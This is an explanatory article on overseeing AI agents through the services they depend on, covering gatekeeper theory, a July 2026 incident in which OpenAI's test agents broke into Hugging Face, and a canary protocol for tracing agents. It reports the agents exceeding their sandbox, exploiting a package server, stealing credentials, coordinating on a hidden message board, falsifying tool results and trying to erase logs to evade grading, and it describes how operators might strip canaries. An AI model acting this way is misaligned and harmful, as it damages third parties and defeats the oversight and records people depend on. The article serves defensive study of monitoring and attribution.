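# Monitoring AI agents through the tools and services they depend on

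## What AI agents depend on and what each provider can see

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions through software with little human direction. People use agents to write programs, fill in forms, search the web and buy things. The person or organisation that sets up and runs an agent is its operator. Few operators own everything their agents use. A typical agent runs on a server rented from one company, sends requests to a language model on another company's computers, and uses websites, software repositories and payment networks that belong to others. A dependency is any outside service that an agent needs in order to act.

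Dependencies matter for oversight because the company that provides a service can often observe what an agent does there, and can refuse to serve it. A dependency whose provider can do both is an oversight point. Oversight points work without the operator's cooperation, which is useful when the operator is careless or malicious, or has lost control of the agent. But each provider sees only its own part of the agent's activity. In the July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, two companies held separate logs of one agent system (stored records of events such as requests, including their times and the accounts that made them).

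### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions and reports the results back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The software first assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. It sends the prompt to the model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another organisation's service. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds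 of tool calls.

Codex resends the conversation with each request because it does not rely on the server to remember earlier rounds. If every round adds about *k* tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the *n*th request carries roughly *nk* tokens, and *n* rounds send *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. For a hundred rounds of 1,000 tokens, the last request holds 100,000 tokens and the whole task sends about five million. The model provider, the company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it, can therefore see almost the whole history of the task in one late request: what the user asked for, each action that the model proposed, and what came back.

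The conversation history that the model provider receives has gaps. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, so later requests no longer carry the full text. The operator's software reports the results of commands run on the operator's machine, and the provider has no direct way to check them. The provider also sees only what passes through the model. If the model writes a small program and the operator's software runs it, the program may contact a thousand websites, but the provider receives only the program's text and whatever output the software returns.

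Some tools are programs on the same computer as the agent, and others are services elsewhere. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing a tool to a model and calling it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that 20 supported MCP. Codex restricts file and network access for its built-in command tool but not for MCP tools, which according to Bolin must enforce their own limits. Whoever provides an MCP tool therefore controls those limits.

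Staufer and colleagues also found that nearly all of the 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The main exceptions came from Chinese developers with their own models. Three companies therefore supply the models that most leading commercial agents call as they work. But the index covers only publicly available products that are popular or come from a major company, so it is weak evidence about privately built agents, which operators who want to avoid observation are more likely to use.

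### One task and the companies it touches

Suppose a pottery teacher asks an agent to buy a domain name for a new course and publish a page about it. The agent's software runs on a server the teacher rents.

The software sends the request to the model provider with a credential, a password, key or token that proves the right to use a service. The model proposes checking whether a domain name is free. The software queries a registrar, a company that sells domain names, and returns the answer to the model. The model then proposes buying the name. The software submits an order with the teacher's contact details and card number, and the registrar's payment company asks the card network and the card's issuing bank to approve the charge. Next, the model writes the page, and the software uploads it to a web host and points the new name at that host. The loop ends when the model returns a message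 that the page is live.

According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the deployer of an AI system generally has access to all of the system's outputs, while the provider of a tool or service knows only the outputs that concern its own service. The paper uses "deployer" to mean the organisation that operates the system and serves it to users. The table applies this rule to the pottery page, with the model provider as deployer of the model. It lists what each company can normally see, which may be more than the company records.

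| Provider | What it can see | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The teacher's request, the available tools, each action the model proposes, each result the software sends back, and the account that pays for the model | Whether those results are accurate, and anything the software does without consulting the model |
| Server host | The account that rents the server, its payments, when the server runs, how much computing it uses and which network addresses it contacts | The content of encrypted traffic, including the prompts, and the purpose of the work |
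| Domain registrar | The name, the contact details on the order, and the time and network address of the order | The request that led to the order, and whether a person or an agent placed it, unless the agent identifies itself |
| Card network and issuing bank | The card account, the merchant, the amount and the time | The conversation with the model, the finished page, and usually the exact item |
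| Web host | The page, the account that uploaded it, later changes and visits to the page | The teacher's request and the steps that came before the upload |

Only the model provider can connect the purchase with the request behind it, but it knows of the purchase only second-hand. The registrar has a first-hand record of the order but doesn't know the reason for it. Attribution, or linking an observed action to the agent, account and operator behind it, therefore usually requires records from several companies. If the page turned out to be fraudulent, an investigator would probably start with the web host, which could supply an account and the network address that the page was uploaded from. That address would lead to the server host, which could identify the customer. To learn what the customer had asked for, the investigator would still have to find the matching requests at the model provider,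 by account, time or network address, before the provider deleted them.

Providers may keep prompts and responses only briefly, or not at all. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API to monitor for abuse. These logs may include prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days unless the law or the need to prevent harm requires longer. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs. Under the strictest option, Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, but that the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. It previewed a new system to close that gap.

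A commercial product now supports a task much like the pottery one. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells domain names, announced that agents could open an account with it, buy a domain and publish a site. The payments company Stripe, where the user has already signed in, vouches for the user's identity. Cloudflare then creates an account if the user has none and gives the agent a credential. Stripe also supplies a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number, and by default it limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with each provider. The agent can do everything except accept Cloudflare's terms, which a person must do, though a person may also have to approve access or add a means of payment.

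In this arrangement, Cloudflare is both registrar and web host, so one company holds records that the pottery example splits between two. Cloudflare relies on Stripe to identify the customer, but it invites any platform with signed-in users to take over that role. If one does, the identity behind a new account will be as reliable as that platform's own checks. The spending limit protects the user from a large bill without anyone having to judge what the agent is doing, but it would not stop a fraudulent page that costs ten dollars to put up.

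### The proposal for identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to increase visibility, their term for information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used.

An agent identifier is information attached to a request or other output that shows an agent produced it, and possibly which agent and for whom. It could be a watermark in an image, or a line in the header of a web request, the technical information sent with the request. Designers have to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. An identifier can also lead to an "agent card" with details such as safety test results for the underlying system, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. If the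 pottery agent's order carried such an identifier and a complaint followed, a regulator could look up the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. Adoption has been limited. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven had stable, published details that websites could use to recognise their traffic.

Real-time monitoring runs automated checks while the agent is working. A deployer or service provider can flag an action and block it, or pause the agent until the user confirms, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The checks need not store anything, so they are compatible with promises not to keep customers' data. They suit clear rules, such as a usage cap or a ban on sending out sensitive information, because decisions must be immediate. They will miss harm that emerges slowly. Unless the monitor combines data from many agents,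 they will also miss harm that is visible only across those agents, such as a group of trading agents that together push prices up.

Activity logs help people investigate incidents after they happen. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer's logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's logs are better for understanding the effects of the tool itself. They argue that some logs should be kept long after the agent stops running, since its effects may appear late or its user may start another agent for the same purpose. Logging reduces privacy, because when agents handle much of a person's business, a record of what the agents did is close to a record of what the person did.

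All of this is easiest when users reach the model through a deployer. It is harder when someone builds an agent from an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own computers. For such cases, the proposal relies on other suppliers, such as companies that rent out computing power. These companies could notice very large deployments from the amount of computing power used, and could ask the customer for proof of identifiers, monitoring or logs. They would miss an agent as small as the one in the pottery example.

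Tool and service providers could act as what Chan and colleagues call "distributed enforcement mechanisms". For instance, a bank could refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from a deployer it trusts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can avoid the API and use a website as a person would, but they expect many users to prefer the API because it is simpler and more efficient. That is plausible for honest users, but an operator with something to hide has good reason to accept the inconvenience. For high-risk actions, Chan and colleagues suggest proof of human identity, similar to the customer identity checks that banks carry out, though they concede that agents might forge or steal documents. They also warn that if useful services admit only agents from certified deployers, people will have to use those deployers even when their logging is intrusive. Possible remedies include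 voluntary standards, free certification of identifiers, and limiting the requirement to dangerous services such as laboratories that handle pathogens.

The 2024 paper called for further study rather than immediate adoption, and later proposals for agent infrastructure took up similar ideas. Its remark that agents sometimes struggle with even simple tasks is out of date, as Cloudflare's product shows. As agents become more capable, there is more reason to want visibility into what they do, but some ways of getting it become less reliable, especially tests meant to tell software from people.

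### Kraakman's conditions and five questions about any service

Lawyers faced a similar problem well before AI agents existed. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the standard examples. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to the internet and set out Kraakman's four conditions for compelling someone to act as a gatekeeper:

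- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

A fine can deter an operator the authorities can identify, but it cannot stop an agent that is already acting against its operator's wishes. Private incentives can encourage or discourage monitoring. Payment companies look for fraud because they lose money to it, while a model provider may win business customers by promising to keep no data. The law can also discourage monitoring. Zittrain recounts how a New York court in 1995 held the online service Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because it screened its members' posts. The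 court recognised that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. Congress overrode the ruling the following year, but the problem can recur wherever a company that looks for misconduct takes on more liability than one that does not.

Gatekeeping can work only if prevention is reliable and detection is affordable. For AI agents, these two requirements lead to five questions about any service.

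1. *Does the agent need the service?* Withholding cooperation disrupts an agent only if the agent cannot finish its task without it.

2. *Can it get it elsewhere?* This is the matter of market alternatives. Substitution, the replacement of a dependency with one that is unmonitored or less closely monitored, can defeat a vigilant provider. Zittrain describes how newer file-sharing networks did without the central websites and services that courts had been able to shut down. In an agent the change may be small: users can set Codex to send its requests to any service that supports the same API.

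3. *What does the provider see?* A provider cannot detect misconduct that its service does not reveal. The registrar in the pottery example would process a fraudster's order exactly as it processed the teacher's.

4. *Is the record complete, unaltered and kept?* An accountant comes to know a client's business over years. A registrar may deal with an agent for two seconds, so detection often has to wait until someone compares records, and a missing or altered entry can break the chain.

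5. *Who can act on it, and how fast?* Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn away bad customers by simple criteria, and from chaperones, who know their clients well enough to supervise them closely. A registrar can be a bouncer. A model provider that follows the whole conversation comes nearer to a chaperone. Speed matters because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an agent can take several consequential actions before any human notices, and a whistleblower's report may arrive after all of them.

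A provider can do well on all five and still be a poor choice of gatekeeper. For example, a registrar that refused every order from an agent would stop some fraudsters but also turn away the pottery teacher. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, and Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, argued that the traditional theory pays too little attention to the rights of the people whom gatekeepers control, including privacy and freedom of expression.

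## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion: one agent system, two sets of logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the attack was unintended and that the agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

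The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct connection to the internet. Software work often needs packages, ready-made bundles of code that programmers normally download from public sites. OpenAI meant its agents to get packages only through an internal server running Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. The agents left one another messages on this server and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

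In principle, the package server was an excellent oversight point. The agents had no other approved source of outside software, and OpenAI ran the server itself, so it could read the records or cut off access without anyone's permission. One purpose of the arrangement was to prevent "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions". OpenAI was also the agents' operator and their model provider, so it held records that were divided among several companies in the pottery example.

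### Warnings before the intrusion

The earliest trace OpenAI later found on the server was a file an agent wrote on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file for its task left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents came across such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential with write access to the server, so none of this required a break-in.

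By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, partly by using information in the notes. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's account mentions no response to these observations.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights on the server. The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for machines that accept network connections. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

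The agents' activity continued until late on 4 July, when its volume made the server unavailable. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time staff found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and added scripts that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server went online early on 6 July, with some of the vulnerable functions blocked and without the shared credential for new research workloads. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

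The repair dealt with the flaw but not with the agents' communication. Staff had found the message board on 27 June, eight days before the second alert, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware of the board or its significance at that time. The discovery did not reach the people who could have kept the evaluations closed.

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board on the new server.

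### What each company knew in July

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts (records of each agent's actions and written reasoning) and a copy of the agents' main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

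Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked computers). The following table shows what the two companies knew over the next nine days.

| Date in July | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | Does not notice that its agents are inside Hugging Face's systems | Detects the intrusion and cuts off the agents' access on the 13th |
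| 16 | Has not connected its evaluations with any outside intrusion | Announces that an autonomous agent system broke in, but does not know which model powered it |
| 17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Is still assessing the damage |
| 19 | Receives an alert about unusual requests linked to the package server and starts stopping ExploitGym runs | Has already replaced the credentials it knows the intruder took |
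| 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face | Recognises two of the credentials and reports further matches |

Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security signals. A combination of those signals revealed the attack, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure described thousands of automated actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face could not tell whether the attack used a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. In fact, the model provider was running the agents itself, with safeguards reduced on purpose.

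Hugging Face staff investigating the intrusion first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The agents carrying out the attack had no such filters to get past. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers.

The attack had already weakened by the time Hugging Face shut the agents out. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, so the decline should not be credited to anyone's oversight. Hugging Face did remove the remaining agents, and it contacted Modal, a cloud provider, to close off an outside computing environment that the agents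 had been using as a base.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Much of the evidence came from that outside environment. It belonged to a Modal customer, and the agents had broken into it before they reached Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. While responding to the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the customer's environment.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of how it analyzed the retrieved logs. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, covering 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters of related actions. They matched actions in the logs to commands and to answers submitted in the evaluation. They then compared these with Hugging Face's own platform logs, especially those from its API and the machines that process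 datasets.

The agents' logs contained the commands, including failed ones, while the platform logs showed what happened on Hugging Face's side. By combining them, the investigators could connect a command with its effect. They could also infer a motive, since the evaluation submissions suggested that the intruder was after test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of the agents were more interested in how the test was scored. Hugging Face could have reconstructed much less if the agents had worked from a computer that kept no logs or that it could not access. The total of 17,600 counts only the actions that investigators could recover, so the true number may be higher.

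noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. About 44% of the recovered activity therefore took place on a single Saturday.

Most of the actions achieved nothing. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces passages in which Hugging Face describes a successful path hidden among thousands of failures, none of which was a strong signal by itself. Reconstructing the events by hand was impractical, so the company built an AI-assisted process to order them and list the exposed credentials. Even a provider with ample records of an agent's behaviour may still need a great deal of computing power to understand them.

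### How the two investigations met

OpenAI's investigation began with an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its own infrastructure. OpenAI says these attacks were not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, its monitoring might never have led it to Hugging Face.

While tracing the internal attack, staff found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to a user whose credentials had leaked onto the internet. The files OpenAI preserved from the account included credentials for Hugging Face, so on 20 July OpenAI contacted the company to have them replaced.

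Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its response to the intrusion. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account in its investigation.

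These matches vary in strength. A stolen credential that appears in both investigations may point to the same intruder, but many people can use a leaked credential. Agents had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too. The shared storage account was better evidence because two unrelated intruders would have little reason to choose the same stranger's account, although its credentials were also public. The hostname was the most direct clue because it identified a machine that OpenAI operated, and the three matches together made coincidence unlikely.

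These clues were incidental traces, not agent identifiers of the kind that Chan and colleagues proposed, and they became useful only when people at the two companies compared them. OpenAI had read about the intrusion by 17 July, but Hugging Face's public disclosure did not include the hostname or the storage account. If Hugging Face had shared those details privately with the large model providers, OpenAI could have searched its records three days earlier. Publishing them would have been harder to justify, since it might have cast suspicion on the innocent owner of the account. The next section describes a protocol for tracing agents that is meant to help with this problem.

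### Why shared credentials weaken attribution

Suppose the package server's log shows that an agent used a certain credential to create a folder at 14:05. The entry identifies the agent only if no other agent holds that credential. Before the July rebuild, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package server, so the credential alone could not show which of them had made a request.

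Other records can narrow the search. A network address may point to a particular sandbox, and the text of a message may match a command in one agent's transcript. Wijk and colleagues used the second method, although on messages from after the rebuild. They looked for the action that had written each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and estimated from the results that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Somebody with only the server's log could not have matched messages to actions this way, because it required the agents' transcripts.

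Sharing a credential also makes it harder to stop one agent. A provider that revokes the credential cuts off every agent that uses it, including those doing legitimate work, so staff who aren't sure how serious an alert is may hesitate.

Hugging Face had a related problem. Agents used stolen credentials that belonged to real users, so a log entry under one of those users' names might describe something the user knew nothing about. Both companies' logs could show which credential came with a request, but not who sent it.

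The agents had the same problem with attribution among themselves. Anyone could post on their improvised message board under any name, and on 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, which let others check that the same key holder had written them. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and had signed 429 messages between them. Those signed messages could be attributed more reliably than activity under a shared credential.

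### Attempts to alter the records

OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs or message logs to keep the automated grader from detecting cheating. None of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of the models' tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors received.

Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had deliberately falsified tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts they examined, or more than 7%. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise, and the preparations for them remained visible in the transcripts. The investigators also looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but could not rule them out.

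The two findings are compatible if OpenAI meant that no agent had changed the stored logs. An unaltered log can still contain a false statement if the software that reports a tool's result passed on false information. But if OpenAI's monitors relied on the same transcripts that the outside investigators read, a small part of what they relied on was false. OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator, but it still had the usual difficulty of checking tool results.

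Wijk and colleagues found no successful edits to earlier entries up to 13 July, the end of the period they studied. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because sandboxes had reset, and together they covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the message board. The copy of the board dated from 20 July, a day after agents had gained wider administrator access at OpenAI, which may have let them delete or change messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had significantly altered the copy.

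Separate logs at two companies offer some protection against tampering, because an agent must alter both sets to hide an event. That protection was weaker than usual here, since agents held administrator rights in parts of both companies' systems at one time or another.

### Did the dependency expose the agents?

A favourable reading of the incident is that the package server worked as an oversight point. The agents could not avoid it, and all three of OpenAI's alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, led staff to it. Its storage held the agents' messages, mostly in abbreviated but readable English. Wijk and colleagues had the impression that fewer than 5% of the other entries in the part of the server they examined came from ordinary use. OpenAI also used its control of the server to intervene. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages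 and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

The dates count against this reading. From 8 July the rebuilt server carried tens of thousands of messages and served as a route to the internet, and eleven days passed before an alert led OpenAI to intervene. By then the intruders had been out of Hugging Face's systems for six days. The server was also a poor place to monitor agents, because they could take it over. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Once agents had a base on the Modal customer's machine, they used it partly in place of the server. OpenAI's package server could record a request to that outside machine, but not necessarily what the machine did next.

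On a less favourable reading, OpenAI had the warnings it needed and failed to understand them. The observation of 26 May and the alert of 27 June fit this reading well. Staff may even have understood the alert, since they correctly identified both the message board and the use of the server to get at other systems, but they made the wrong decision about it. ExploitGym probably made that mistake easier, because port scans and break-ins are close to what agents in a hacking test are supposed to produce. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

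This second reading better explains the period before 8 July, but it does not explain why no alert prompted staff to investigate until the 19th, eleven days later. That was a failure of detection. OpenAI already knew that agents had misused the server, and the evidence could have been collected, but nobody had arranged for a person or a program to examine it promptly.

Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct. They found between three and six, none of which did so. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people, so human reviewers might have recognised the activity quite easily if they had looked at the right transcripts.

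Reading the transcripts is expensive, however. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days, mostly for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the reading. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and it was one of the two models involved in the attack. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, under the heading *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader pointed out that an employee handling alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents will probably see summaries written by such models. Coordination between agents may not be obvious from any one transcript, so the employee could receive a correct alert and still not understand what was happening.

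No outside body has established why OpenAI's staff responded as they did. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's investigation process from their investigation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. Some readers on LessWrong objected that an investigation on those terms was too narrow or not truly independent. The investigators disclosed the terms and said they stood by their conclusions. Their evidence on what the agents did is strong, but OpenAI is still the main source on how it handled the alerts.

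### OpenAI's changes to monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work rather than in research workloads such as ExploitGym. It has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload where a model has access to tools. The monitors examine tool actions as well as reasoning. OpenAI says that if the system had been running in July, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

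OpenAI also removed the package server from the research environment where the incident took place. It is setting a common standard for monitoring accounts and networks across its research systems, and adding sensors on individual machines and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It is also building tools that can stop all evaluations of a given type at once. Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. The main burst of the attack had come at a weekend, and all three of OpenAI's alerts also fell on weekends.

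The new rules on response time may matter more than the additional sensors. On 19 July, staff began to stop the runs about five and a half hours after the first alert, at 12:03 UTC. By then, agents had gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its reasoning monitors flag concerning activity, and the most severe alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would have required the staff who investigated the 27 June alert to pause the run, because their findings showed that the alarm was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

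## Tracing an agent through its model provider's logs

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations in July 2026 through traces that nobody had planted for that purpose. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting such traces deliberately, so that a model provider can use its logs to find the account behind a harmful agent.

The proposal starts from the same division of evidence as in the pottery example. The victim sees what the agent does, but rarely knows which company's model it runs on or who pays for it. The model provider has the account details and often a record of the actions the model proposed, but it cannot tell which of its many simultaneous conversations led to a stranger's complaint. Tracing the agent therefore requires knowing which provider's logs to search and what to search for.

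Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already bridge this gap one case at a time, using platform records, payment trails and legal orders. They argue that this will be too slow when agents cause many incidents at the same time. Their evidence is indirect: a growing backlog at the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, and a forecast of how many business applications will include agents.

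A watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in generated text, can show which model wrote a message but not which account was using it, and thousands of accounts may use the same model. Only the provider can link a conversation to an account, so tracing an agent to its account requires a signal sent from outside that appears in the provider's logs.

### How the protocol works

Suppose a company sets up an agent to win back lapsed customers, and the agent finds that messages appealing to guilt are effective. One former customer starts to receive dozens of them a day and complains to an authority, meaning a body that model providers have agreed to deal with, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team. Only the authority can request a search of the providers' logs.

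1. The authority chooses a distinctive signal, which Chocron and colleagues call a canary. In this case it could be a made-up reference code, HX48-213Q.
2. The authority puts the code in a reply to the agent and notes the time, say 10:42.
3. It sends the code and a narrow time window, perhaps 10:42 to 10:47, to the participating model providers. It may have to ask several, because it doesn't know which of them hosts the agent's model.
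4. Each provider searches the model calls it logged in that window. The agent's software gave the driver's reply to the model so that the model could answer it. The code is therefore in one provider's logs, next to the account that made the call.

That provider can then warn the company, slow the agent down or suspend the account. It can do so without telling the authority who the customer is, or it can hand over the account details where the law allows.

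Some agents do not accept replies, so the authority has to place the signal where it expects the agent to go next and set up an alert for when the agent reads it. This is easiest if the agent keeps returning to one place. It is harder if the agent works through a predictable list, such as the employees of one organisation, and harder still if the authority knows only what kind of target the agent prefers.

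Unlike an agent identifier, which works only if someone attaches it, a canary needs no cooperation from the operator. It also doesn't require operators to constantly disclose who they are, since providers search their logs only after a complaint.

### Lexical and semantic canaries

The bus driver's reference code is a lexical canary, a distinctive string of characters that the provider finds by exact matching. It works as long as the operator's software passes incoming text to the model unchanged. If an operator expects an investigation and has the text reworded first, the code may be lost.

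A semantic canary is a pattern in the meaning, style or structure of the content, such as a certain topic in a certain tone, or the layout of a web page. The provider looks for it with a classifier, a program trained to recognise the pattern in many wordings.

Chocron and colleagues expect that removing a canary will impair the agent when the agent needs the content that carries it. An agent that runs a phone scam has to respond to the caller's mood and subject, so it cannot hold a convincing conversation if its operator strips these out. Removing some lexical canaries would also impair the agent, since a hacking agent cannot open files if it never sees their correct names. But some of the paper's semantic canaries seem dispensable. One is a habit of adding asides in parentheses, which a scammer's agent could do without.

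To make selective removal harder, the authority picks its signals at random from a larger set. Let *n* be the number of possible signals, *k* the number planted and *m* the number that the provider must find to report a match. The operator may know all *n* possible signals, but not which *k* the authority planted. If the operator removes *r* of the possible signals, it escapes detection only if those include more than *k* − *m* of the planted ones.

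If *n* = 50, *k* = 25, *m* = 18 and *r* = 8, all eight removals would have to hit planted signals for the operator to escape. The probability of this is the number of ways to choose 8 signals from 25, divided by the number of ways to choose 8 from 50, or about 0.2%. (The paper gives 0.38%, from an approximation.) But an operator who removed half of the 50 possible signals would escape more than 99% of the time. Random selection therefore protects the scheme only if the agent becomes useless before its operator has removed that many.

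### Tests on conversations, web pages and hacking challenges

An earlier version of the paper describes experiments in three settings. In each, the researchers compared agents that passed text to the model unchanged with agents whose software altered it first.

The conversation tests used 21 harmless scenarios, such as customer support, and 21 malicious ones, such as scams and harassment. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, wrote the 12-turn chats and 40-post forum threads. When the text reached the model unchanged, exact matching found nearly every lexical canary, with almost no false matches. After the text was reworded, only about one in five canaries survived in the main results, though an appendix reports about 60%. At either rate, lexical canaries are unreliable against an operator who rewords incoming text.

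The web experiment used 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of websites. Many web agents remove parts of a page before sending it to the model, which can delete a canary unintentionally. The researchers tested 30 kinds of lexical canary against seven common ways of processing a page. A fake book number in the visible text survived on at least 99.7% of pages under six of the methods. Under the seventh, in which a language model chose what to keep, the book number survived on 84.5% of pages, while a code in a hidden form field survived only 1.5% of the time. An authority that doesn't know how an agent processes pages should therefore put its signal in visible text.

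The hacking experiment came closest to real use. An agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B tried to solve 15 practice challenges, each on a purpose-built website. The researchers then added a filter that tried to strip lexical canaries from everything the agent read. Canaries in file names still reached the model 77% of the time, those in visible text 70% and those in hidden form fields 50%. With the filter, the agent's successes fell from 23 in 45 runs to 4. This is the paper's best evidence that removing canaries worsens an agent's performance, although a more careful filter might do less damage.

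The next table gives the results for semantic canaries.

| Setting | Signals planted | Signals required for a match | Sessions found, text unchanged | Sessions found, text reworded | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 | 7 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking challenges | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | Close to none |

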